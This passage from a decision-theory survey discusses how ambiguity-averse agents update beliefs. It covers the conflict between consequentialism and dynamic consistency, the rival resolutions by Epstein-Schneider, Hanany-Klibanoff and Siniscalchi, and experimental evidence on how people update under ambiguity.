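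An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) explain why in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, using two versions of the staged bet. The agent plans to choose black if a yellow ball pays nothing, and red if a yellow ball pays 10. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, both versions offer the same choice between 10 on black and 10 on red, so consequentialism requires it to choose the same colour in both. Dynamic consistency requires it to follow its plans, which means choosing black in the first version and red in the second.

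This argument does not use the maxmin formula or any updating rule, so a better rule can't avoid the conflict. It assumes that the agent cares only about what a plan pays in each state, not how many steps it takes. Theorists call this assumption reduction. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, traces the conflict to the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts pay the same in some state, changing their common payoff there must not change their ranking. Any agent who satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency must rank the urn's bets according to this principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate. We should therefore expect reversals from ambiguity-averse agents in general.

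The conflict arises in only some decision trees. It doesn't arise, for example, if the agent hears whether the ball is black. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes theorists as choosing two of three ingredients: full freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Each of the main responses gives up, or at least restricts, a different one.

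### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both principles and restrict the set of priors. They fix in advance the order in which information will arrive, and require the set to be rectangular relative to that order. For a single report on whether E occurred, a set C is rectangular if, for any priors P, Q and Q′ in C, the distribution

R(·) = P(E) × Q(· given E) + P(not E) × Q′(· given not E)

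is also in C. In other words, the agent can take its opinion about the report from one prior, and its opinions about what would follow each possible report from others, and the combination is still a prior it takes seriously.

In the urn example, this condition holds if the possible reports are "black" and "not black". Every prior gives black a probability of 1/3. Given "not black", the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1. Any combination therefore puts 1/3 on black and splits the other 2/3 between red and yellow, and the set already contains every such split.

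The condition fails if the report is either "yellow" or "not yellow". Under the prior with no red balls, "not yellow" has probability 1/3. Under the prior with no yellow balls, black has probability 1/3 once the agent hears "not yellow". Combining the two gives black a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but black doesn't have that probability under any prior in the set.

Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some technical conditions, a maxmin agent who satisfies consequentialism is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. If the set is not rectangular, they suggest replacing it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn example, the probability of black then ranges from 1/9 to 1. Enlarging the set would not change the agent's beliefs after the report, because the added priors only recombine opinions it already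 had, but it would change how the agent values bets before the report.

| Act | Before, original set | Before, enlarged set | After "not yellow", either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3.33 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent can work backwards to find the value of each bet. The bet on black will be worth 3.33 after "not yellow" and 0 after "yellow". In the worst case, "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3, so the bet is worth 1.11 now. The bet on red or yellow will be worth 0 after "not yellow", which is certain in the worst case, so it is worth 0 now.

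The agent no longer reverses any ranking, and the value of the bet on black now responds to the report. But to achieve this, the agent gives up one of Ellsberg's choices from the start and prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". It also values the bet on black as if only about 13 of the 120 balls were black, although it knows that 40 are.

The problem remains with a less extreme set of priors. Epstein and Schneider's own example corresponds to knowing that the urn has between 20 and 60 red balls. Under the original set, "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 before the report and "black or yellow" is worth 5. Enlarging the set lowers the first value to 4.44 and leaves the second at 5, which reverses their ranking. Epstein and Schneider conclude that in some settings ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic.

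The drawback is even clearer in the example of the boxer, the wrestler and the coin, where the bet on heads was worth 5 at first and 0 after either report from the witness. Under a rectangular set, a bet's value beforehand is a worst-case average of its values afterwards, so the bet can't lose value after both reports. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular for the witness's report therefore makes a bet on a fair coin worth 0 even before the witness reports.

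Epstein and Schneider think the method is much more natural when people form beliefs one step at a time. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by one each period, and the agent thinks the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever happened before. These one-step beliefs automatically generate a rectangular set, so the agent never has reason to abandon a plan. A bet that pays 10 after two rises in a row is worth 1.6 at first and 4 after the first rise. The set has to include processes in which the chance of a rise varies with the history, but an agent who doesn't understand the process may well want to include them. Their later learning model builds beliefs in the same way.

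Difficulties arise when the agent has firm opinions about bets that depend on more than the next report. This happens with the urn, because the agent knows the combined share of red and yellow, and the report separates the two. Epstein and Schneider argue that when the set of priors starts out as a list of possible models of the world, the enlarged set should not replace that list, because it represents both those models and the agent's habit of reasoning backwards. They see no sensible choices that the enlargement would exclude in the economic applications they discuss, though they admit they cannot prove there are none.

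The recursive approach restricts the agent's attitude toward ambiguity as well as its set of priors. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that in problems of consumption over time, under the standard form of monotonicity, the approach implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion: adding the same amount of utility in every state does not change how wary of ambiguity the agent is. The maxmin rule already has this property, but some other models of ambiguity aversion do not.

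### Dropping the priors that would upset the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their agent keeps its original set of priors and makes its plan. When the news arrives, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, choosing them so that the plan is still best.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the idea with the staged bet in which yellow pays 10. The agent planned to choose red, but after the report "not yellow" a bet on red is worth 0, because the set of priors still includes one with no red balls. If the agent drops every prior that gives red a probability below 1/6, the worst remaining one gives red a probability of (1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3 after the report. The bet on red is then worth 3.33, the same as the bet on black, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

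Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent choose mixtures of the available bets, so under their own rule the agent drops more priors. With the cut-off at 1/6, a half-and-half mixture of black and red is worth 5 after the report, so the agent would switch to it. To prevent the switch, the agent must drop every prior under which red is less likely than black, which moves the cut-off to 1/3. If yellow pays nothing and the plan is to choose black, the agent drops the priors under which red is more likely than black. The table shows the results when the agent keeps as many priors as it can.

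| After "not yellow" | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Updating every prior, whatever yellow would have paid | 3.33 | 0 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, if yellow would have paid nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, if yellow would have paid 10 | 3.33 | 5 |

The agent therefore keeps each of Ellsberg's rankings in the version of the problem where it had planned on that ranking. Conservative updating also preserved both rankings when δ was above 1/2, but only because the agent kept giving weight to yellow, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's agent accepts the report completely.

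The agent's beliefs after the report depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, and can also depend on which other options were available. Suppose the agent knows that between 30 and 50 of the balls are red. It could then avoid every reversal by giving black and red a probability of 1/2 each after "not yellow", which would make it indifferent between them whether yellow would have paid nothing or 10. Now add a third option that pays 5.28 if the ball is black or red, with the payoff for yellow unchanged. Beforehand, the agent still prefers its original plans. To keep to them after the report, it must give black a probability of at least 0.528 if yellow would have paid nothing, and red a probability of at least 0.528 if yellow would have paid 10. No single set of beliefs can meet both requirements. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no maxmin updating rule can guarantee dynamic consistency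 while ignoring the options the agent had.

They also show that this condition can't be strengthened much. It applies only to the chosen plan, and compares it only with available plans that have the same payoffs if the event does not occur. Consistent updating becomes impossible for some maxmin agents if we add any one of three requirements: that the agent preserve its ranking of the plans it rejected, that it compare its plan with options it never had, or that it never become indifferent between the chosen plan and one it had thought strictly worse.

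When the set of priors is rectangular for the news in question, the agent does not need to drop any priors to stick to the earlier plan, so the rule that keeps the most priors gives the same result as updating all of them. Hanany and Klibanoff's approach therefore agrees with Epstein and Schneider's whenever the latter applies without enlarging the set of priors. It also covers reports such as "not yellow".

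### Foreseeing the reversal

The third response is to accept that the agent will change its mind and have it plan accordingly. Siniscalchi adopts an idea that Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The agent works out what it will choose at each later stage and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. Economists call this consistent planning, or sophistication.

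Suppose the agent can enter the staged bet in which yellow pays 10, or take a safer option that pays 5 on black, 5 on red and 10 on yellow. The safer option is worth 5. The staged bet would be worth 6.67 if the agent were going to choose red, but the agent knows it will choose black, which makes the bet worth only 3.33, so it takes the safer option. It would give up as much as 1.67 to enter the staged bet with a binding commitment to red. If yellow pays nothing under either option, the agent's later choice no longer conflicts with its plan, because it plans to choose black and will do so. The staged bet is then worth 3.33 and the safer option 1.67.

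Theorists often describe such an agent as several selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi shows that this is unnecessary, because the agent's foresight is reflected in how it ranks whole decision problems before any of them begins. It values the staged bet that offers both colours the same as one that offers only black, but less than one that offers only red. An adviser could therefore recommend removing the black option, because the agent itself wants this at the start, although it will later regret losing the option.

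Foresight protects the agent from paying the pointless fee, but it can make the agent turn down free information that is true and relevant. Suppose yellow pays 10 and the agent can choose its colour now or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses now, it chooses red, a bet worth 6.67. If it waits, it will choose black, which it values today at 3.33. It would therefore give up as much as 3.33 to avoid hearing the report.

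An agent who expects to underreact to new information may also pay to limit its later choices, but it regards those choices as mistakes. The ambiguity-averse agent in this case will apply Bayes' rule correctly to every prior, so neither its earlier nor its later preference rests on a calculation error.

### The argument over sunk costs

In 2009 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a debate about whether problems like these discredit ambiguity aversion itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argued that they do. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality: a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after having the analysis explained to them, without receiving new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people would be embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices after seeing their consequences, even though the choices may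 seem to pass the test in isolation.

The first example is about money already spent. The agent may pay 3 to raise the payoff for yellow from nothing to 10. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. Paying and planning to bet on red is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, while not paying and planning to bet on black is worth 3.33, so the agent pays. If it is dynamically consistent, it then bets on red after learning that the ball is not yellow. If the price were 4, it would not pay and would bet on black. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the payment only lowers every payoff equally. Yet the agent bets on red if it has paid and on black if it hasn't, which looks like the familiar mistake of letting sunk costs influence a decision.

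Siniscalchi replied that the cost has no direct effect on the agent's choice. Even if the cost were zero, an agent who starts with the better payoff for yellow would choose red, and one who starts without it would choose black. The cost only determines which of these situations the agent enters. I think this is right, so the example does not show an agent trying to recover lost money. The agent's choice does depend on what yellow would have paid, but that is what giving up consequentialism means, and anyone who accepts Hanany and Klibanoff's approach has already agreed to it.

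Al-Najjar and Weinstein have better objections to that approach. They imagine asking the agent why it threw out some priors only after paying, when it had learned the same thing about the ball either way. They also point out that the rule doesn't help the agent decide what to do, because the agent must find its best plan before it can work out which beliefs support that plan. A Bayesian can wait for the news and solve only the problem that arises, which may be far less work if many things could happen.

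Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings and offers a clearer example. It uses the same urn of 120 balls. The agent knows that 40 are black and at most 44 are red, then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 10, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule puts the probability of red between 0.50 and 0.52, so hardly any ambiguity remains. If yellow would have paid nothing, the rule puts it anywhere between 0 and 0.50. Yet ambiguity is supposed to depend on the quality of the agent's information, which is the same in both cases. Siniscalchi adds that this happens only under ambiguity. Agents who violate expected utility but have one probability for each event can stick to their plans without changing their view of how likely red is compared with black.

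The example makes it hard to interpret the surviving priors as what the agent believes. They are easier to defend as describing someone who made a plan for good reasons and intends to carry it out. But then the plan explains the beliefs, so citing the beliefs to justify the plan would be circular.

### The argument over free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to sophistication because, they argue, a rational person should not pay to avoid evidence. A statistician who preferred not to look at some of the data ought to be embarrassed. They accept that commitment can be reasonable in other cases, such as when a player in a game commits to influence an opponent, or when a smoker flushes away cigarettes because the craving will come whatever the smoker thinks about it. But a set of priors is only the agent's own model of its situation, and the agent can change that model if it leads to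 choices the agent wants to prevent.

Siniscalchi answered that the agent does not dislike information. By waiting for the report, the agent gains information but loses the ability to commit. If it could commit to any plan, information could never hurt, because it could plan to ignore the information. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the information is worthless even with commitment, because the agent can already get the same bets by choosing now.

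A modified version separates the two effects. One option pays 10 on black or yellow, and the other pays 10 on red. Without information, the agent takes the first, which is worth 3.33. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, it plans to take the second option after "not yellow" and the first after "yellow". This plan amounts to a bet on red or yellow and is worth 6.67. Without commitment, the agent takes the first option after either report, which is again worth 3.33. The information therefore adds 3.33, and the inability to commit removes all of that gain.

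In another example from Siniscalchi's 2011 paper, information keeps some of its value even without commitment. Either A or B is true, and a signal points to one of them. The agent has two theories and also considers mixtures of them.

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Signal A, fact A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Signal A, fact B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal B, fact A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal B, fact B | 0 | 0.8 |

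The agent wins 10 for guessing the fact correctly. Without the signal, either guess is worth 1. The signal is right 80 per cent of the time under both theories, so a commitment to follow it is worth 8. But once signal A arrives, the fact is certainly B under the second theory, so guessing A is worth 0. Guessing B is worth about 1.1, because B has a one-in-nine chance even under the first theory. The agent therefore guesses against the signal, and does the same after signal B. Guessing against the signal is worth 2 when valued before it arrives, so the signal still adds 1, compared with 7 if the agent could commit to following it.

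The arithmetic supports Siniscalchi's claim that ambiguity-averse agents can value information, but it also gives Al-Najjar and Weinstein a better example than their own. The agent knows that the signal is usually right and that following it would be the best policy, yet it will do the opposite each time. A weighted average of the two theories would prevent this unless nearly all the weight were on one of them.

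Siniscalchi's more general defence is that theorists should let people reconsider their preferences first and study only those that survive. If someone is still dynamically inconsistent after reflection, there is no point in complaining about it, and it is sensible for them to plan around it. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment reflects their own tastes. The argument shows that sophisticated agents are coherent, but not that anyone's preferences would survive the reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that a person clever enough to foresee the reversals would remain averse to ambiguity, though neither side offers evidence. Both sides agree that a naive agent who pays the fee and then switches isn't behaving rationally.

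### The argument over which reports to allow

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that Epstein and Schneider's approach covers only reports that don't make the agent's choices inconsistent. Learning that a ball is not yellow is ordinary, and a theory of rational choice should specify how the agent responds to any information it has. If the agent updates every prior after such a report, its preferences still reverse. If it enlarges its set of priors first, it is consistent, but it no longer makes the choices that the theory was meant to explain.

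In *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, Mukerji (2009) replied that many of their main arguments do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity. Mukerji had helped develop one of these, a recursive version of the smooth model, in which the agent takes a cautious average over its priors instead of looking only at the worst case. Such an agent works backwards from the final choice in each problem, so it does not reverse its plans or choose options that are worse in every state.

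This is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Hanany and Klibanoff's argument about the two versions of the staged bet also applies to the recursive smooth model. An agent who solves both versions backwards must choose the same colour in each, and so can't make both of Ellsberg's choices. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) identifies the condition under which the smooth model satisfies both principles, and it is much like rectangularity.

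Mukerji's other points are harder to dismiss. One is that the appeal of ambiguity aversion is easier to see in the real-world problems that reasonable people face than in the urn. This fits Epstein and Schneider's view that their method suits environments where people think one step ahead. Another is that models of ambiguity can help explain economic behaviour whether or not the behaviour is ideal. The explanations of investors' responses to news, for example, do not depend on anyone making Ellsberg's choices in a staged bet. But explaining how investors behave does not show that they are right to behave that way.

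In *Rejoinder*, their reply to the critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley, another early theorist of ambiguity, with exposing important weaknesses in the Bayesian approach. The approach includes no standard for what makes a belief reasonable and no account of how people should form one. This is a substantial concession, because someone with little information about an urn may be consistent as a Bayesian and still have no good reason for the prior they chose. The conflict between the two principles shows that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, but the Bayesian alternative has some too.

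An observer could tell the responses apart by varying the staged bet. Someone who plans in Hanany and Klibanoff's way will choose red after "not yellow" if yellow would have paid 10, and black if it would have paid nothing. A sophisticated agent will choose black in both cases, but will pay beforehand to commit to red when yellow pays 10. An agent with Epstein and Schneider's enlarged set will also choose black in both cases, but will not pay to commit. Siniscalchi ended the 2009 reply by suggesting that evidence about how people choose in such situations would help more than further debate over principles. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) reports an experiment on which of the two principles people violate.

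## Testing whether people's preferences are sticky

Siniscalchi asked for evidence about how people actually choose, but a choice that stays the same after new information is hard to interpret. The person's beliefs may not have changed, or they may have changed while the person also became more wary of ambiguity, so that the two effects cancelled out. The options may also have differed too much in value for a real change to affect the choice.

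### Separating beliefs from attitudes

Experiments often miss small changes in how much people value a bet because they ask people to choose from a short list. In *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, Bland and Rosokha (2021) asked people to choose between a bet and each of nine sure amounts from $6 to $30. The bet paid $33 if a marble drawn from an urn of four was black and $5 if it was white. A risk-neutral Bayesian who knew the probabilities used to fill the urn would value the bet about $6 more after six black draws in a row, but only about $1.50 more after two black draws and one white. Most of the sure amounts were $3 apart, so a $1.50 rise could leave all nine answers unchanged.

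Matching probabilities give a finer measure. The experimenter compares an ambiguous bet with a bet on the same prize that has a known chance of winning, and looks for the chance at which the person likes both bets equally. Since both bets pay the same amounts, the person's attitude to risk matters much less.

Asking about the opposite event also helps. After the analyst's favourable report on the drug trial, the maxmin agent's matching probability for failure would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, while its matching probability for success would stay at 0.5. Asking only about success would make it look as if the agent had learned nothing. If both figures had risen from 0.3 to 0.45, the person would favour neither outcome more than before but would be less troubled by ambiguity. An experimenter couldn't tell from the two figures whether the person now perceives less ambiguity or minds it less.

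Repeated draws help distinguish slow learning from a strong initial opinion. Suppose two Bayesians each start by giving black a probability of 0.5, but the first person's opinion carries as much weight as two draws and the second's as much as 18. Three black draws raise the first person's probability to 0.8 and the second's to only 0.57. Both have updated correctly, but an experimenter who assumes everyone starts with the weaker opinion would call the second person sticky.

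Conditional bets can test whether people follow their own plans. The experimenter asks what someone would choose after each possible piece of news, then delivers the news and asks again. If the two answers differ, the person has departed from their plan, regardless of what a Bayesian would have chosen.

### Do people keep to their plans?

The three-colour urn can test updating rules. After learning that the drawn ball is not yellow, an agent who updates every prior still prefers black to red, while one who keeps only the best-fitting priors (maximum likelihood) switches to red. Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler used a similar design in 2000, without paying people for their choices. According to Konstantinos Georgalos's summary in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, updating every prior described the answers more often than maximum likelihood did. In 2012, Dominiak, Duersch and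 Lefort also found support for updating every prior, and they observed many departures from earlier plans.

These results count against maximum-likelihood updating, but someone who ignored the report would also still prefer black to red. The other pair of bets is more informative because updating every prior reverses the preference for "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", while ignoring the report does not change it.

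Dominiak and his co-authors asked people to imagine the news, but Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam real news about a real draw. A volunteer filled a bag with 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red. The rest were blue or yellow in a proportion that only the volunteer knew. The odd-numbered and even-numbered cards had the same mix of colours. Participants chose a colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even, and could win €10.

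Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many are blue. Choosing red both times wins with 66, so the first bet is slightly better, and neither bet is ambiguous. The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even and let people choose again. The announcement made the first bet ambiguous. If the card was odd, red would win with 33 of the 100 odd cards, while blue might win with anywhere from one to 67.

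Learning that the number is odd gives no information about the card's colour, so a Bayesian has no reason to switch. An ambiguity-averse person who considers only what can still happen should switch to red, while one who keeps to the plan should stay with blue. Staying with blue in this task is therefore a sign of dynamic consistency rather than of a failure to learn.

A separate Ellsberg test classified 51 participants as ambiguity averse and 66 as neutral. Among the averse, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. The pattern was clearer among the 22 averse people who had started with a mixed bet, of whom 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. About 10 per cent of the neutral people who had started with a mixed bet switched to red.

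This result counts against Hanany and Klibanoff's rule as a description of most ambiguity-averse people, since an agent who followed the rule would have kept to the plan. It doesn't distinguish between the rules that respect consequentialism. Every prior gave "odd" a probability of one half, so maximum likelihood, threshold updating and updating every prior all predict the switch to red.

Another 18 of the 51 averse people chose red both times at the start and stayed with it, so they violated neither principle. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect these people used a mental shortcut, because it is easier to see that red is safe than that the mixed bet is. An agent with Epstein and Schneider's enlarged set would also choose red throughout, since it would imagine few blue cards among the odd numbers and few yellow ones among the even. But participants did not know they would learn anything before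 the final draw, so they had little reason to enlarge their sets of priors to suit that news. The shortcut seems more likely, especially as the mistake cost only about five cents on average.

Because the second choice came as a surprise, the experiment could not show whether people foresee their own reversals. Participants in Georgalos's experiment had the chance to, because they knew from the start that they would receive information and could then choose again. A transparent machine kept 20 balls (4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow) in constant motion, so that people could watch them but not count them. In each of 60 tasks, the 58 participants divided tokens among the three colours, learned that the ball was not one particular colour, and could then redivide their remaining tokens.

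They also knew that the computer chose at random between the two true reports it could give. Hearing "not blue" therefore doesn't change the odds of red against yellow, and a Bayesian leaves the remaining tokens where they are. So does a resolute person, who is averse or attracted to ambiguity but sticks to the plan. The two divide the tokens differently at the start, so the analysis needs both stages to tell them apart. Naive and sophisticated people both reallocate, but only sophisticated people plan for it.

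About half of the participants behaved like Bayesians. Of the others, most fitted the sophisticated type, a few the naive type and very few the resolute type. This agrees with the Rotterdam results on which principle people give up, and it supports Siniscalchi's account of how they plan. But the classification depends on a fitted formula for preferences, and in this task maximum-likelihood updating and updating every prior give the same predictions.

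*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (2023) reports a similar experiment with two successive decisions about dividing a sum of money. A substantial share of participants showed no dynamic inconsistency, because they were resolute, sophisticated or ordinary expected-utility maximisers. When the money was hypothetical, slightly more people were myopic, and most treated the ambiguity as ordinary risk. This is a reason to be cautious about Cohen and his co-authors' results, since their participants had no money at stake.

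### Learning from repeated draws

In these experiments the news either ruled out a colour or removed a hedge. Other experimenters let people watch an urn over time, which is closer to the situation Epstein and Schneider modelled.

For *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, Moreno and Rosokha (2016) recruited 113 students at Purdue University. Each urn held four marbles, including at least one black and one white. About half of the students saw the experimenters determine the colours of the other two marbles by a procedure with known chances (compound risk). The rest knew only that each of the two could be either colour. The experimenters then drew four sets of three marbles, with replacement. Before the first set and between sets, students chose between sure payments and a bet on black.

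Moreno and Rosokha used these choices to estimate each group's initial probability of black, the number of draws that this initial opinion was worth, and the weight on new draws, which is 1 for a Bayesian. Both groups started with a probability of 0.48 and an opinion worth a little under five draws. The weight on new draws was 1 under compound risk but about 1.4 under ambiguity. According to these estimates, three black draws raise the probability of black to 0.68 under compound risk and 0.72 under ambiguity. The difference then grows, because the model multiplies the weight by the same factor again with each set. By the fourth set, the ambiguity group treats each draw as if it were about three and a half draws.

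Conservative updating instead predicts a weaker response than a Bayesian's. The experiment is less informative about ambiguity aversion, because the students were initially no warier of the ambiguous urn than of the compound one. They also bet only on black. Moreno and Rosokha chose this design because people who can bet on both colours may use one bet to hedge the other, but the estimated probabilities therefore reflect attitudes as well as beliefs.

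Bland and Rosokha offered bets on both colours, accepting the risk that participants would hedge. Their 84 participants in Texas each faced compound and ambiguous urns and saw two sets of three draws from each. They then tested whether each person fitted Bayes' rule or Epstein and Schneider's model of learning. Around 60 per cent were Bayesian with both kinds of urn. Another 25 per cent were Bayesian with compound urns but used multiple priors with ambiguous ones, as the model predicts for an ambiguity-averse learner.

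For people who used many priors under ambiguity, the average reevaluation parameter was 0.83, which means a strict test of fit. This is evidence against the idea that they update every prior, which corresponds to a parameter of zero. The other averages describe priors that put the chance of black between about 0.18 and 0.84, each held as firmly as if it were based on about 120 earlier draws. The table shows what an agent with these averages would pay for a bet of 10 on black, compared with a Bayesian who has the average estimates for that group.

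| | Before any draws | After three black | After three white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many priors | 1.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian | 5 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

After the black draws, the agent discards its low priors and the price jumps. After the white draws, it keeps the lowest prior, which is so firm that it hardly changes. The same person could therefore seem to overreact to one run of draws and ignore the other. These averages may not describe any single participant, but the example shows why bets on one colour don't fully reveal how people respond to new information.

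The classification also depends heavily on which priors the analyst allows. The figures of 60 and 25 per cent come from a flexible family of priors that includes chances of black below 1/4 or above 3/4, though everybody knew that the urn held at least one marble of each colour. When Bland and Rosokha allowed only beliefs about the three possible urns, 58 per cent of people seemed to use many priors with both kinds of urn, and only 22 per cent seemed to be Bayesian throughout. The flexible family fitted the choices far better. So if the analyst assumes that people's beliefs match the description of the urn, someone whose beliefs don't match it can look like a user of many priors.

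In *Separating the Effects of Beliefs and Attitudes on Pricing under Ambiguity*, Li and Wilde (2021) measured beliefs more directly. An urn held 100 black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and 102 people in Frankfurt guessed the number of white balls before the first of 15 draws and again as the draws went on. They earned €2 whenever the guess was exactly right. They also priced a bet on drawing white from this urn and the same bet on an urn known to contain the mix they had guessed.

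Suppose someone guesses 50 and values the known 50–50 bet at 4.8 out of 10 but the ambiguous bet at 4. The gap of 0.8 can't come from the person's guess, which is the same in both, or from their dislike of ordinary risk, so Li and Wilde attribute it to ambiguity. They then compared each price with that of a neutral person who starts at one half and later adopts the observed share of white balls. The table shows the average discounts as percentages of the neutral price. The figures for risk are the total minus the other two, and a negative discount means people paid more than the neutral price.

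| Source of the discount | Before any draws | After 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.7 | −8.3 |
| Attitude to risk | 2.0 | −2.9 |
| Attitude to ambiguity | 10.7 | −4.0 |
| Total | 13.4 | −15.2 |

At first, ambiguity accounted for most of the discount. After 15 draws its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so people's prices could rise even if their guesses did not. This agrees with Epstein and Schneider's prediction for a fixed urn, and counts against models in which ambiguity persists or grows as draws accumulate. (The average total after 15 draws exaggerates the typical case, since the median was only −2.7 per cent.)

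The guesses themselves were sticky. On average, people moved only about 36 per cent of the way from their last guess towards the observed share of white balls. If that share stays at 40 per cent, someone whose guess is 50 lowers it to 46.4 after one more draw and to 41.1 after five, so most of the lag disappears within a few draws.

Whether this lag departs from Bayes' rule depends on the person's initial beliefs. The scheme rewarded people for naming the most likely number. A Bayesian who began by thinking all numbers were equally likely would name the observed share, while one who already thought the number was probably near 50 should move less. Li and Wilde estimated people's initial beliefs separately and found most of them fairly flat, which supports their view that people underreacted.

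### Signals of unknown quality

People can work out what a draw from the urn itself tells them. Epstein and Schneider's account of bad news concerns reports of unknown accuracy, and *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2019) describes an experiment with such reports. About 150 people in Toronto bet on an urn that was equally likely to contain nine red balls and one black or one red and nine black. The experimenters then added equal numbers of red and black balls to a copy of this urn and drew a ball from the mixture as a signal. One group knew that the experimenters had added five of each colour, while the other knew only that they had added either none or 45 of each.

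The signal is strong if they added none and weak if they added 45 of each. The table shows the probability that a ball from the original urn is red. The last row gives the worst case for a bet on red, for an agent who doesn't know how many they added.

| Balls of each colour added | After a red signal | After a black signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
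| 45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| None or 45, worst case | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

A Bayesian's probabilities after each of the two possible signals must average to their probability before the signal, because the two signals are equally likely. This is true however reliable they think the signal is, so Epstein and Halevy could test for Bayesian updating without knowing what people believed about the added balls. They asked for matching probabilities before the signal and after each colour, and counted people as approximately Bayesian if the average of the two later probabilities was within 2.5 percentage points of the first.

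Of those who knew how many balls the experimenters had added, 47 per cent passed the test, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not know. Many people made outright errors, such as valuing the bet on red more highly after a black signal. When these people are excluded, the shares are 64 and 40 per cent, so confusion does not account for the whole difference.

The worst-case rule does not predict most of the departures from Bayes' rule. Among people who made no errors, the share whose average fell below the starting figure rose from 14 to 27 per cent when the signal was ambiguous, but the share whose average rose above it also grew, from 23 to 33 per cent. The responses to bad news are even harder to reconcile with the rule. After an unfavourable signal, a Bayesian who thought both mixtures equally likely would put the chance of winning at about 0.32, and a maxmin agent would put it at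 0.18. Of the 86 people with ambiguous signals, 78 gave a figure clearly above 0.32. Most also gave a figure below the Bayesian one after good news, so they responded weakly in both directions, as if they took the signal to be mostly noise.

This is evidence against the asymmetry between good and bad news in Epstein and Schneider's market model. It fits better with conservative updating, or with Noor and Yang's idea that people distrust the source. But Epstein and Halevy point out that a Bayesian who thought the experimenters had probably added 45 balls of each colour would respond in the same way.

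In a later version of their paper, Epstein and Halevy (2023) distinguish their test from one by Shishkin and Ortoleva, who looked for dilation. If an ambiguity-averse person updates prior by prior, messages like those in Tang's example of the coin and the urn should make them willing to pay less for a bet on the coin, whichever message arrives. Shishkin and Ortoleva found no such drop among their ambiguity-averse participants.

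Participants did not change the value they put on the bet after a message that was as likely to be false as true. This result counts against updating every prior and then using the worst case, even if badly fitting priors are discarded. Tang's rule predicts the unchanged value, but participants would also leave it unchanged if they simply thought such a message could be ignored. A Bayesian who thought so would do the same, so the participants' preferences were not sticky by that comparison.

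### Whether people adjust, and how far

Some people may not respond to new information at all, while others respond only partly, and an average response doesn't distinguish these two kinds of stickiness. *Sticky Belief Adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2017) separates them with a double-hurdle model, which estimates whether a person changes their answer and, if so, by how much.

The experiment involved no ambiguity. One urn had seven white balls and three orange ones, and the other had three white and seven orange. The experimenters used the first urn with a known probability of 0.6. In each of seven stages, they drew eight balls, one at a time with replacement. After every draw, 245 people stated the probability that the ball came from the first urn. A payment rule rewarded accuracy, and the analysis corrected the answers for each person's attitude to risk.

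A Bayesian would have changed their answer at least a little after every draw. In the basic version of the task, people repeated their previous answer on average about 19 times out of 49. That average rose to 23 when the experimenters presented the draws as sums to check, and to 27 when people had another task available to distract them. People had about a 47 per cent chance of changing their answer when there was no evidence against it, and this chance rose as contrary evidence accumulated. When they changed their answer, they typically moved about 41 per cent of the way to the Bayesian one, on a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. People who changed their answers less often also tended to make smaller changes, and only three of the 245 participants overreacted.

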